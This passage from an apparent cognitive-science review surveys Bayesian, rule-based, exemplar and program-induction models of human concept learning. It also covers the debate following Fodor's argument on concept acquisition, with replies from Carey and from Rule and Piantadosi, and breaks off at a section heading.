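The calculation assumes that the examples were picked from the objects that satisfy the rule. If someone had instead picked from all eight objects and then said whether each one satisfied the rule, both rules would predict the same answers for large red objects, and the odds would stay at 2:1. The diner's situation is closer to this second case if she chooses restaurants without knowing when they take payment, and closer to the first if a friend lists three places as typical of those that take payment early. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people favoured the narrower hypothesis more often when told explicitly that the examples came from the category. But they did not do so consistently, so the formula is at best an approximate description of how people reason.

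It does explain a puzzling change in how people generalise. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum told eight people that a computer program accepted some numbers up to 100 and rejected others. They saw one or four accepted numbers and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 more. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9, and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave high ratings to powers of two and low ratings to almost everything else. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave high ratings to nearby numbers and gradually lower ratings to numbers further away.

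Psychologists had often attributed such patterns to two processes, one that applies rules and one that judges similarity. Tenenbaum obtained both patterns from one calculation. His model considers 5,083 hypotheses, including mathematical properties and all ranges of consecutive numbers, and averages their predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. Four examples therefore multiply the odds of "powers of two" over "even numbers" by almost 5,000, and that one rule dominates the average. When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, many overlapping ranges fit about equally well, and their average looks like a judgment of similarity. The model explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that ignored the size of the hypotheses explained 74%, and one that used only the smallest hypothesis explained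 47%.

Real examples also include mistakes and exceptions. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, built a model, called Rational Rules, that tolerates them. It assembles a rule through a series of choices, such as whether to add another condition and which feature to test. The prior of a rule depends on the probabilities of all these choices, so longer rules are less probable. For objects with four features, the prior is about 0.0017 for a rule that tests one feature, and 0.00000006 for a rule that offers two alternatives with two conditions each. The likelihood is proportional to

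e^(−bQ)

where Q is the number of examples that the rule gets wrong and b measures how reluctant the learner is to dismiss an example as an outlier. If b is small, a simple rule with two errors can beat a complicated rule with none. Seeing the same examples again has the same effect as raising b, so the model moves from simple, imperfect rules to complicated, accurate ones during training. In an experiment by Stephen McKinley and Robert Nosofsky, people made a similar shift. They began with two features that were each fairly reliable and later relied on a perfectly reliable combination of two others.

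### Which rules people find hard

If people favour short rules, they should find rules harder to learn when the shortest way of expressing them is long. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied rules that pick out four of eight objects like those above. These rules fall into six types, if rules that differ only by swapping features or reversing their values count as the same type.

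| Type | Example | Terms in shortest formula | Errors by the Rational Rules model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1 | 0% |
| II | Red and large, or blue and small | 4 | 17% |
| III | Red but not both small and square, or blue, large and square | 6 | 24% |
| IV | Red but not both small and square, or blue, large and round | 6 | 24% |
| V | Red but not both small and square, or blue, small and square | 6 | 25% |
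| VI | Red and either large and round or small and square, or blue and either large and square or small and round | 10 | 48% |

People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III to V, which were about equally hard, and type VI hardest. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) partly repeated the experiment and found the same order.

Feldman noticed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* that the number of terms in a rule's shortest formula, which he called its Boolean complexity, predicts this order exactly. "Red and large, or red and small" has four terms as written, but it is equivalent to "red", so its complexity is 1. "Red and large, or blue and small" cannot be shortened, so its complexity is 4. Without compression, a learner would have to list all three features of each of the category's four members,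 which takes 12 terms.

Feldman then tested 41 types of rule, with three or four features each. Participants studied drawings of imaginary amoebas that differed in features such as the number and shading of their nuclei. One screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members of a species, and participants then classified each amoeba from memory. They did worse as the rule's complexity increased. They did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species, even though reversing the labels does not change the rule's complexity.

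This second effect resolved an old puzzle about "and" and "or". People learn "red and large" more easily than "red or large", although both rules have two terms. Among four objects that combine two colors, red and blue, with two sizes, large and small, one object fits "red and large" and three fit "red or large". The second rule excludes only the small blue object, so it has the same structure as the first with members and non-members swapped. On Feldman's account, people have no special preference for "and" but find a category easier to learn when it has fewer members.

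Complexity and labelling together explained about half the variation in performance. This is a lot for a theory with so few assumptions, but other influences may account for the rest, especially in the categories with four features. In a commentary titled *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important within a restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept.

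A rule's complexity also depends on the primitives available. If a learner has a primitive "matches", which is true when two features are both at their first value or both at their second, type II needs only two terms, "colour matches size". The order of difficulty is therefore evidence about people's primitives as well as their preference for short rules. It does not show that people form rules at all, because, as Nosofsky and Johansen point out, a model that only stores examples and compares new objects with them also accounts for the six types very well.

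### The problem of search

Most of what people learn is more complicated than a test of three features. Recipes and long division have steps that repeat, branch and depend on earlier results. Bayesian program induction extends to such cases if the hypotheses are full programs. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, applied it to artificial languages, some of which resemble structures in English. In one, every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, much as every "if" needs its own "then". From correct strings alone, their model learned a program that puts an a at the start and a b at the end, then decides at random whether to insert another such string between them. The program can produce strings longer than any it was learned from.

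However, a learner can use Bayes' rule to score a program only after thinking of it. Twenty primitives can form 400 sequences of two and about ten trillion sequences of ten. Most of those sequences are not usable programs, but the number of usable ones also grows exponentially with length. Neural networks can improve through many small adjustments, each guided by how the error changes, but programs often can't be improved gradually because changing one symbol can make them fail completely.

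In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) proposed that people search more efficiently because they know ways of revising programs. They tested this on 100 functions that turn one list of numbers into another. For example, [1, 3, 9, 7] might become [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and most people quickly guess that every number appears twice. They find it much harder to see why [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. The rule is to take the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers.

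The model, called MPL, searches for programs that revise other programs. For the doubling function, three revisions are enough:

```
MEMORISE     f([1, 3, 9, 7]) = [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]

SPLIT        f([1, 3, 9, 7]) = 1, 1, followed by f([3, 9, 7])
             f([3, 9, 7])    = 3, 3, followed by f([9, 7])
             and so on, until the list is empty

GENERALISE   f(x, then the rest) = x, x, followed by f(the rest)
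```

The first revision copies the example into the program. The second breaks it into steps of the same form. The third keeps what the steps have in common and puts a variable wherever they differ, much as SME lines up two cases. MPL derives the final line from the structure of the example, whereas an ordinary search would have to find it by trying combinations of primitives. The prior depends on both the final program and the series of revisions that produced it, so a program can be long but still easy to find. Versions of the model that used only the program or only the revisions did far worse.

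Rule and colleagues compared MPL with 389 people, most of whom had never programmed. For each function, a person saw 11 lists one at a time, typed a guess at the function's output for each, and then saw the right answer. A guess counted as correct only if the whole list was right. People were right 52% of the time on average, ranging from 4% to 87% across functions. Participants with substantial programming experience did only slightly better than those with none (53% against 49%), so the task did not mainly test programming knowledge.

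With 500,000 search steps per guess, MPL and Fleet, an earlier model that searches the same space of programs without revisions, both learned about as well as people. But half of all human responses took less than 14.7 seconds, and to try 500,000 programs in that time, a person would have to test about 34,000 a second. When both models were limited to 5,000 steps, Fleet learned far fewer functions, while MPL still learned at least 84% as many as it had with 500,000.

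Even 5,000 steps may be near a person's limit. A quarter of responses took longer than 29.5 seconds, which allows roughly 3,000 to 6,000 steps at 5 to 10 milliseconds each. If a step took half a second or more, which seems more realistic for conscious thought, a person could take at most 60 in that time. With only 50 steps, or even 20, MPL did worse but still performed within the human range. This makes the idea of revising programs much more plausible than blind search, although nobody knows what counts as one step in a person's head.

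The researchers supplied the revisions and chose many of the functions to suit them. MPL's weakness on recursion shows how much the choice of revisions matters. A recursive function applies itself to part of its own input, as the doubling function does. MPL found non-recursive solutions to non-recursive problems in 97.0% of runs, but recursive solutions to recursive problems in only 34.4%. It never made a correct prediction for 12 functions, all of which involved recursion, and it had no suitable revision for 11 of them. The 12 included reversing a list, adding up its numbers and finding the largest one, all of which people did well. People evidently have techniques that MPL lacks, and the model does not explain where people acquired them.

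Rule and colleagues also tested two systems based on neural networks, and both did worse than MPL. The stronger one was Codex, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, so the comparison does not show what current networks can do.

### Programs that reproduce people's mistakes

Wrong answers can reveal more about a person's method than right ones, but people can go wrong in too many ways for researchers to write a program for each by hand. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used large language models to write the programs automatically. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

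For each wrong answer, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers start with a reference program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a language of 160 basic operations.
2. A language model receives the puzzle, the reference program and the wrong answer. It proposes 15 sets of changes to lines of the program that might lead to that answer.
3. Software makes the changes and removes any lines that no longer affect the output.
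4. The researchers run each altered program and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer. On grids of ten or more cells, they allow up to two cells to differ.

The language model can propose any explanation, and running the program is the only test of whether it works. LeGris and colleagues applied the method to 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people, after excluding near misses and answers that merely copied a grid from the puzzle. The method reproduced 49.1% of these attempts. On half of the puzzles, the researchers also tried every possible single-line change to the correct program, more than 16 million programs in all. These programs reproduced only 25.8% of the errors on those puzzles, compared with 52.5% for the language model's proposals. Many mistakes therefore correspond to programs that are close to the correct one but differ from it in more than one line.

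The altered programs were shorter than the originals, as one would expect if people settle for simpler rules. But the method favours short programs, because it can replace or remove lines but not add them. LeGris and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure with the correct answer in place of a wrong one. On the puzzles with human-written reference programs, the programs for correct answers were 5.2% shorter than the originals, and those for errors were 19.1% shorter. The difference of 13.9 percentage points is a better estimate of how much people simplified. It may still be too high, since the method probably failed to reproduce errors that came from overcomplicated rules.

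A program can also show which examples a person's rule fits. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape out red and all the others blue. The most common mistake was to make the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues estimate that 20.9% of the reproduced errors came from rules that fit some but not all of the examples. Another 1.7% came from rules that fit every example and were therefore legitimate alternatives to the intended one.

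The researchers interpret these results as satisficing, or accepting the first solution that seems good enough. This is plausible for programs that fit some of the examples, but more than three quarters of the reproduced errors correspond to programs that fit none. Someone who used such a program cannot have checked it successfully against any example. She may have understood the rule but misapplied it to the last grid, or reached her answer in some other way.

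The order of the examples also seemed to matter. On the same puzzles, 41.0% of the partial matches fit the first example or the first few, and 17.0% fit the last example or the last few. Bayes' rule cannot produce this difference, because multiplying the likelihoods of the examples gives the same result in any order. All the examples stayed on the screen, so forgetting is an unlikely cause. A person might form a rule from the first example, check it against the next and stop too early. But puzzle designers may also put the simplest example first, and an oversimplified rule would then tend to fit the early examples however the solver found it.

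LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to mistakes by two language models that reason at length before answering. They tested one of them at three levels of effort.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening of error programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
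| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |

People solve an average of 59.9% of these puzzles on a first attempt, while the best current models solve nearly all of them. The less accurate the model, the more its mistakes simplified the rule. Like people, all the models most often went wrong by choosing the wrong feature, such as position instead of oddity. However, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort favoured the early examples as people did. The puzzles that were hard for people also differed from those that were hard for models. The correlation between their success rates was at most 0.34, whereas the correlations among the models ranged from 0.49 to 0.82.

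These results limit what a matching program can prove about people. The method works at least as well on neural networks, which were not built to store rules in this language of grid operations, although the networks write out their reasoning, so some of their rules may be explicit in the text. LeGris and colleagues stress that a matching program identifies a rule someone may have applied, not how the person found it. Often more than one rule fits: half of the reproduced errors matched two or more different programs. In a test on errors the researchers had created themselves, the method recovered the exact program behind the error only about two thirds of the time. It also failed to reproduce about half of the human errors, which may need larger changes to the program or may not follow any coherent rule.

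### Categories without sharp edges

The rules discussed so far give a definite answer for every object, but many everyday categories do not seem to work that way. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common and found only overlapping similarities. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed that people consistently regard some members of a category as better examples than others. In two of their lists, fruit run from orange and apple down to tomato and olive, and vehicles from car and truck down to wheelbarrow and elevator. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis found that the most typical members share the most attributes with other members of the category and the fewest with members of other categories.

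People are also unsure where categories end. *Natural categories* describes an experiment in which Princeton students decided whether various things belonged to a category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, and many gave a different answer in a later session. A rule that returns only yes or no does not obviously account for such borderline cases. The diner would meet the same difficulty if she wondered whether a place with no waiters and a till by the door is a proper restaurant.

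Exemplar models explain these findings without any general rule. The learner stores individual examples and compares each new object with all of them. In a well-known version by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, the probability of putting an object in category A rather than B is

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

where S_A is the object's total similarity to the stored members of A, and S_B its total similarity to those of B. To find the similarity of two objects, the model starts at 1 and multiplies by a number below 1 for each feature on which they differ.

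Medin and Schaffer tested the idea with objects that had four features, each with two possible values:

```
Category A   1112   1212   1211   1121   2111
Category B   1122   2112   2221   2222
```

No single feature separates the categories, although a 1 in any position is a sign of A. Object 1111 is not on either list. If each difference multiplies similarity by 0.3, its total similarity to the members of A is 1.29, since four of them differ from it in one feature and the other in two. Its total similarity to the members of B is 0.22, so the model puts it in A with a probability of about 86%. In a later replication, people put it in A 82% of the time, more often than they did most of the members of A they had studied. Exemplar models can therefore explain why an object seems typical of a category to someone who has never seen it before.

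Defenders of rules have two replies. The first is that each rule gives a definite yes or no for every object, but the learner is unsure which rule is right. In the example of the eight objects, suppose the only candidates are "red", "large" and "red and large". After the three large red examples, their posterior probabilities are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6. The probability of belonging to the category is then 1 for a large red object, 1/6 for a small red one and 0 for a small blue one. This already looks like a scale of typicality.

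Goodman and colleagues found that the Rational Rules model explained 98% of the variation in people's judgments of Medin and Schaffer's objects. The exemplar model explained 96% and had at least four adjustable numbers, while Rational Rules had one. But uncertainty about the rule cannot fully explain why people find some members of a category more typical than others. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although they know exactly which numbers are odd. Since people can grade the members of a category that has a sharp rule, typicality is also weak evidence against rules.

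The other reply is that people combine a simple rule with a few memorised exceptions. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, illustrate such a model, called RULEX, with Medin and Schaffer's categories. One learner might decide that objects with a 1 in the first position belong to A and the rest to B. This rule works for all but two of the nine objects, 2111 and 1122, and she can remember enough about those two to classify them correctly. Another learner might start from the third position and remember different exceptions.

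RULEX and the exemplar model predict similar averages, so the evidence that distinguishes them comes from individuals' answers. After training, each person classified seven new objects, and Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley counted how many people gave each pattern of answers. RULEX predicted these counts reasonably well, but the exemplar model predicted them very poorly. Averaging had hidden differences among people, as it did with the power law of practice. In other experiments, people remembered the exceptions better than the objects that followed the rule, which also fits Schank's account of reminding.

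The dispute is not settled in favour of rules. In *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, Choi asked people to find a rule that related given features. This task should have suited RULEX, but ALCOVE, a neural network based on stored examples, fitted the data better. Nosofsky and Palmeri do not consider RULEX sufficient alone, and they aim for a hybrid model in which people both form rules and compare new objects with stored ones. A symbolic model could include both processes. ACT-R could store an exemplar such as 1112 as a memory chunk, because it is a list of discrete values. Evidence for exemplars therefore counts against general rules more than against symbols.

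Rules and exemplars both depend on which features the learner uses to describe the world. Goodman and colleagues note that if objects vary continuously in two features, their model could equally well use the sum and difference of those features, but its predictions would change. The diner's inference may also depend on her features. If she already thinks of some restaurants as places where customers could easily slip away without paying, "such places take payment first" is a short rule, and three examples may be enough for her to find it. She might never consider the same rule if she had to build that description out of doors, crowds and sight lines, because the rule would then be much longer.

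## How a learner gains concepts it could not express before

A concept such as "place where customers can easily slip away" would let the diner form some rules that she otherwise could not, but she must first acquire the concept. Apart from NEO, which develops its own codes from raw observation, the models of concept learning described so far start with a fixed set of primitives and only combine them. Fodor argued that people are limited in the same way, because nobody can learn a concept that they could not already express.

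### Fodor's argument

Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor’s Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, published the transcript of a symposium at which Fodor presented two versions of his argument. The older version comes from his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*:

1. To learn a concept, a person forms hypotheses about what it applies to and tests them against experience.
2. She can test a hypothesis only if she can already express it.
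3. No combination of other concepts is equivalent to a primitive concept, so any hypothesis that captures a primitive concept already contains it.
4. Nobody can therefore learn a primitive concept.
5. Most everyday concepts are primitive, so nobody learns most everyday concepts.

Suppose "red" is a primitive concept and a child is trying to learn it. The correct hypothesis is that the concept applies to red things, but a child who can think that already has the concept. The same problem arises in the experiments on coloured shapes. Someone who works out that a category contains the large red objects already had "large", "red" and "and", and has only learned which combination is correct. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* that Fodor called this belief fixation and did not count it as learning a concept.

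Fodor thought most everyday concepts were primitive because attempts to define them kept failing. To paint a wall seems to mean to cover it with paint, but an explosion in a paint factory could cover a wall with paint without painting it. If "carburettor" has no definition either, then on Fodor's view nobody learns the concept of a carburettor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for every future invention. His objection makes the conclusion look absurd, but as Rule and Piantadosi point out, it does not identify the faulty step in the argument. Fodor himself wrote in 1981 that he was not convinced and did not expect his readers to be.

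By 2005 he believed his argument no longer needed the claim about definitions. If someone can think about being an unmarried man, he argued, she already has the concept "bachelor". To learn that concept, she would have to test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, which requires thinking about being an unmarried man. So people cannot learn even the concepts that have definitions. This version of the argument depends on a very low standard for having a concept. By that standard, the diner had the concept "prepaid restaurant" as soon as she could think about restaurants, paying and the order of events, even if she had never put the three together.

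### Unlearned does not mean innate

Fodor's argument is mainly about expressive power, the range of thoughts that a learner's primitives and rules of combination allow. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to a programming language such as Python. Writing more programs in Python does not expand what the language can express. Likewise, if learning only selects among combinations of primitives, it cannot extend the range of possible thoughts.

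At the symposium, Fodor said that a concept that is not learned need not be innate, because experience may produce it by some process other than testing hypotheses. His examples included imprinting, in which a young animal becomes attached to something it encounters early in life. He later proposed that people learn a stereotype, such as that of a dog, and that the brain then automatically produces the corresponding concept. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) describes him as relying on purely biological processes to avoid concluding that all concepts are innate.

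Another speaker at the symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler, denied that babies test hypotheses, since they have no concepts to form them with. She proposed that babies instead redescribe what they see in a simpler form, using about 16 innate primitives for space and motion. On her account, a baby's first concept of an animal is of something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. If she is right, babies acquire "animal" without testing a hypothesis, but the concept does not increase their expressive power, because it consists of primitives they already had.

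### How a child learns what "seven" means

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the psychologist Susan Carey accepts that most everyday concepts are primitive. But she denies both that people learn only by testing hypotheses and that every new concept is a logical combination of old ones.

One of Carey's counterexamples is the indigo bunting, which migrates by the stars. The part of the sky that indicates north shifts over thousands of years, so the birds are unlikely to have evolved an innate picture of it. A nestling finds the point around which the night sky turns and stores the pattern of stars there. When experimenters made a planetarium's sky turn around a different point, the birds later used that point as north. According to Carey, the bird considers no alternatives, so it learns without testing a hypothesis. Rule and Piantadosi reply that the bird may only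 be filling in the location of a star it was already prepared to represent. Carey herself regards what the bird learns as closer to perception than to a concept.

Her kangaroo example is more relevant to people. Someone who first sees a kangaroo can set up a new symbol meaning "the same kind of animal as that one" and store what the animal looks like. A follower of Fodor could answer that this phrase is a combination of old concepts. But the learner does not treat the stored description as a definition, because the animal may turn out to be an unusual kangaroo or even a mutant raccoon. The symbol stands for kangaroos because it is linked to them, and the learner could not have built that link from existing symbols alone.

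Number words take much longer to learn. As Carey, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, explains, infants can represent roughly how many things there are and can keep track of a few individual objects. The first ability is too imprecise to distinguish 10 from 11, and the second stops at about three objects. Language adds words such as "a" and "some". None of these lets a child think of exactly seven. Carey's proposal, which she calls bootstrapping, has five stages:

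1. Shortly after her second birthday, the child can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at things, but the words mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d".
2. She learns to apply "one" to any group that matches a stored model of a single object. Seven to nine months later she does the same with "two" and a model of two objects, and later with "three" and "four". Until then, larger number words mean roughly "some".
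3. She notices that when she counts three things, she ends on the word she already uses for a group of three.
4. She lines up the two orders, so that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one thing.
5. She concludes that this works for every word in the list she knows. "Seven" now means one more than "six", although she has no stored model of seven objects.

The process takes about a year and a half to two years from when the child learns to recite the list of counting words. Carey supports the claim that the child's understanding changes by showing that different tasks give the same result. A child who can't hand over five toys on request also can't say how many there will be after someone adds one to a group of five. Adults whose culture has no counting words also show no sign of having concepts of exact larger numbers. These findings are good evidence that the list matters,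 but they don't rule out that the child comes to understand it by combining existing concepts.

Carey finds further support in Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained for over 30 years. Alex could label groups of one to six objects and had learned to name the written digits from 1 to 6. Pepperberg then taught him to name the digits 7 and 8, and taught him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. He had never heard the new names applied to groups of objects. When she first showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he gave the right name. With eight, he first said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. In later tests of his understanding, he was right 11 times out of 12. Alex had no memorised counting list, so he cannot have gone through all of Carey's stages. But he extended an order he knew to new symbols, without any feedback that could have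 confirmed a hypothesis.

Steven Piantadosi and colleagues had offered a rival account in 2012, a program that learns number words by combining primitives. It begins with 15 primitives, including concepts for groups of one, two, three and four and a way to find the next word in the counting list, and it allows recursion. One of its hypotheses is, in effect, "If there is one object, answer 'one'. Otherwise, take one away, count the rest and give the next word." The program learns "one", "two" and "three" in order, as children do, before it reaches this rule. Its expressive power does not increase, because the 15 primitives could express the rule from the start.

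Carey objects that the program considers over 11,000 hypotheses and treats as explicit concepts what children have only implicitly. She adds, crediting Lance Rips and colleagues, that nothing in the program explains why a child would consider only those 15 primitives when the child has many others that might be relevant. Adding them would make the search far larger. These objections are good reasons to doubt that children learn this way, but they do not show that children lack the concepts to express the rule.

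The philosopher Georges Rey made a similar objection to Carey's theory. He distinguishes possessing a concept, or having the potential to use it, from manifesting it, or being able to use it now. In his view, Carey explains how number concepts become manifest, but expressive power depends only on which concepts a person possesses. Carey replies that possession in this sense is trivial, because everyone agrees that a baby has the potential to think about seven one day. She adds that a bunting that has not yet seen the sky could learn to use any of many stars to find north, but it has no list of those stars in its head.

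Rey also asked why the child concludes that each number word means one more than the word before it, when her experience with small numbers fits indefinitely many other rules. Carey answers that real learning mechanisms have built-in constraints, and that it takes experiments to discover them. But Rule and Piantadosi cite the philosopher Jacob Beck's observation that Carey does not specify which analogies the child could draw. If the child chooses from a fixed space of analogies, that space may already include the right answer.

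Carey concedes that nobody knows how much logic infants have. If they have enough to express arithmetic, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count increases expressive power, but would still maintain that her account describes how children learn.

### Having a thought by luck

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, grants Fodor's claim that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, but denies that someone who considers a hypothesis must already have been able to consider it. Suppose a student draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and gets number 58. In one ordinary sense, she was not able to draw ball 58, because she could not have done so on request.

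Many models of concept learning generate hypotheses by random sampling, because there are too many to check one by one. If people do something similar, the diner might happen to combine "customer", "leave" and "without paying" into a thought that she could not have produced reliably before. If the thought explains what she has seen, she can store it and return to it whenever she likes. She has then gained the concept by testing a hypothesis, without the circularity that Fodor described.

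As Rule and Piantadosi point out, this answer works only for learners that depend on chance. It also adds no expressive power, because the diner already had all the parts of the thought. Deigan explains how the diner could learn "place where customers can slip away", but randomly combining old parts would not give her a new primitive.

### Minds with unlimited and limited memory

Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor that learning does not increase expressive power in principle, but unlike him, they conclude that people have no expressive power left to gain. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. People can learn to operate such machines on paper, so Rule and Piantadosi infer that human minds are equally general. If a concept is a kind of computation, as they assume, people can already express every possible concept.

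A universal computer can run any program, but running a program does not by itself connect a symbol to carburettors or to the colour red. Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, could have run any program about colour in her black-and-white room without ever seeing red. If having a concept partly depends on being connected to the right things in the world, a mind that can run any program could still have concepts to gain.

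Rule and Piantadosi also argue that a concept can have parts even if it has no definition. A text file is made of bits, not smaller files. Likewise, "carburettor" may consist of simpler computations that are not themselves concepts, even if it cannot be defined in terms of other concepts. A learner could then test hypotheses built from those parts. This removes Fodor's reason for thinking that most concepts are unlearnable, although researchers have yet to discover what the parts are. Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that it does not answer Fodor's later argument, which also applies to concepts with parts.

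To answer that one, they reject the idea that a person either has a concept or lacks it. They define

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

where T(c) is the total information needed to specify concept c, and R(c) is the information the learner still has to extract from her surroundings before she can represent it. They illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can display the book, but only if someone types in nearly all of that information. Now suppose a program has 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. The user has to supply only the right order, and choosing one of the 19! possible orders takes about 57 bits. Both programs can display exactly the same texts, but the second already has nearly all of this one.

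On this definition, any experience that makes a concept easier to select, including what Fodor dismissed as belief fixation, is a step towards learning it. This fits how people seem to acquire concepts, a little at a time. But it partly replaces Fodor's question, which was whether someone can come to have a thought that was previously impossible for her. Rule and Piantadosi do not measure T or R for any real human concept.

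The case of a learner with limited memory comes closer to Fodor's question. Suppose someone can combine at most five symbols at a time. She cannot form a concept that takes six. But if she first forms two groups of three symbols and names each group, she can express the larger concept by combining the two names. Fodor knew that limits on memory restrict what people can think, but he considered them theoretically unimportant. They matter a great deal for a theory of how people learn, because the concepts a person forms first affect which ones she can form later.

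### Storing a concept and using it again

A concept library stores expressions that the learner has already built, so that she can use them as if they were primitives. ACT-R and Soar also store the results of earlier reasoning, but their new rules mainly save time, whereas a library changes which hypotheses the learner can find. DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, was an influential example. It alternated between solving problems and searching its solutions for shared parts to add to its library. It was designed to solve harder problems, not to reproduce the mistakes of a person with little time and memory.

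Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested whether people store and reuse concepts in this way, in four experiments with 570 participants. The participants watched animations in which a "magic egg" touched a stick and changed how many segments it had. The eggs had different numbers of stripes and spots. In the first experiment, the hidden rule was

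new length = stripes × old length − spots

After three animations, participants wrote down what they thought the rule was and predicted the outcome for eight new pairs of eggs and sticks. They then watched three more animations, with summaries of the earlier ones still on the screen, and did both tasks again.

Suppose the diner takes part and sees the following examples, which use invented numbers but follow the same rule.

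| Example | Stripes | Spots | Old length | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The learner sees A, B and C first and works out that the stripes multiply the length. In D, she expects a length of 6 but sees 5, and the egg has one spot. In E, the length is two less than she expects, and the egg has two spots. She now only needs to subtract the number of spots from the length given by the rule she already understands.

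Her friend sees D, E and F first. The stick grows twice and disappears once, and he decides that it grows if the egg has more stripes than spots and shrinks if it has more spots than stripes. This rule fits all three examples, and also B and C, but not A, where the egg has more stripes than spots and the stick stays the same. He could start again, but it is easier to add an exception for eggs with only one stripe. Psychologists call this a garden-path effect, because a reasonable first step leads the learner away from the answer.

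The real participants behaved much like these two. Zhao and colleagues compared groups that saw the same six examples, with the two sets of three in opposite orders:

| | Simple examples first | Complicated examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Final predictions that matched the hidden rule | 44.7% | 22.6% |
| People who stated the hidden rule at the end | 37.8% | 6% |
| People whose first guess was complicated | 31.7% | 89% |

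Random predictions would have matched the rule 5.9% of the time. Among people who saw the simple examples first and realised that one feature multiplies the length, 79% later stated the whole rule. Among those whose first guess after the complicated examples was complicated, half kept it or made it more complicated. As with the coloured grids, Bayes' rule alone cannot explain why the order of the examples mattered.

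In another version of the task, people first learned about stripes and then saw spots only on eggs with exactly one stripe, so the examples fitted two equally simple rules, "stripes × length − spots" and "stripes × (length − spots)". In the first two experiments, 24.5% of participants stated the first rule and only one person stated the second, as one would expect if people had stored "stripes × length" and reused it whole.

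The result was less clear when other participants saw the spots first. If they had reused their first idea, they would have stored "length − spots" and multiplied it by the stripes. Only five people gave that rule, while 8.7% still gave the original one. People seem to prefer to add or subtract separate effects, whatever order they learn them in. Participants could also scroll back to earlier examples, so they did not always use the evidence in the order they first saw it.

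Zhao and colleagues modelled these results with a library that grows after each round of search. When the model needs an expression, it either builds a new one or takes one from the library:

P(build a new one) = (α + Nd) / (α + C)

P(take z, if reusing) = (M_z − d) / (C − Nd)

Here C is the number of entries in the library, counting repeats, N is the number of different entries, and M_z is the number of times the expression z occurs. The constants α and d control how readily the model builds a new expression. If α is 1, d is 0.5, and the library has ten entries, four of them different, the model builds a new expression 27% of the time. When it reuses one instead, it picks "stripes × length" 56% of the time if that expression accounts for five of the ten entries, compared with 6% for an expression stored once. Length doesn't affect the chance of reuse, so a long expression that has often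 been useful is more likely to be reused than a short one that has not.

The version that matched people best searched very little, usually combining only one level of expressions at a time. It also considered the examples in both orders, as people might when they scroll back. A model without a library, based on Rational Rules, could not reproduce the effect of order because it tended to find the hidden rule from all six examples whatever their order. Several models that used similarity or regression did even worse, but they had only three to six examples to learn from, so they were weak baselines.

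Zhao and colleagues gave the library model no way to express "if", so it could not form many of the complicated rules that people stated after a bad start. The model therefore reproduces how often people fail on the garden path better than it reproduces their thinking.

### Which concepts are worth keeping?

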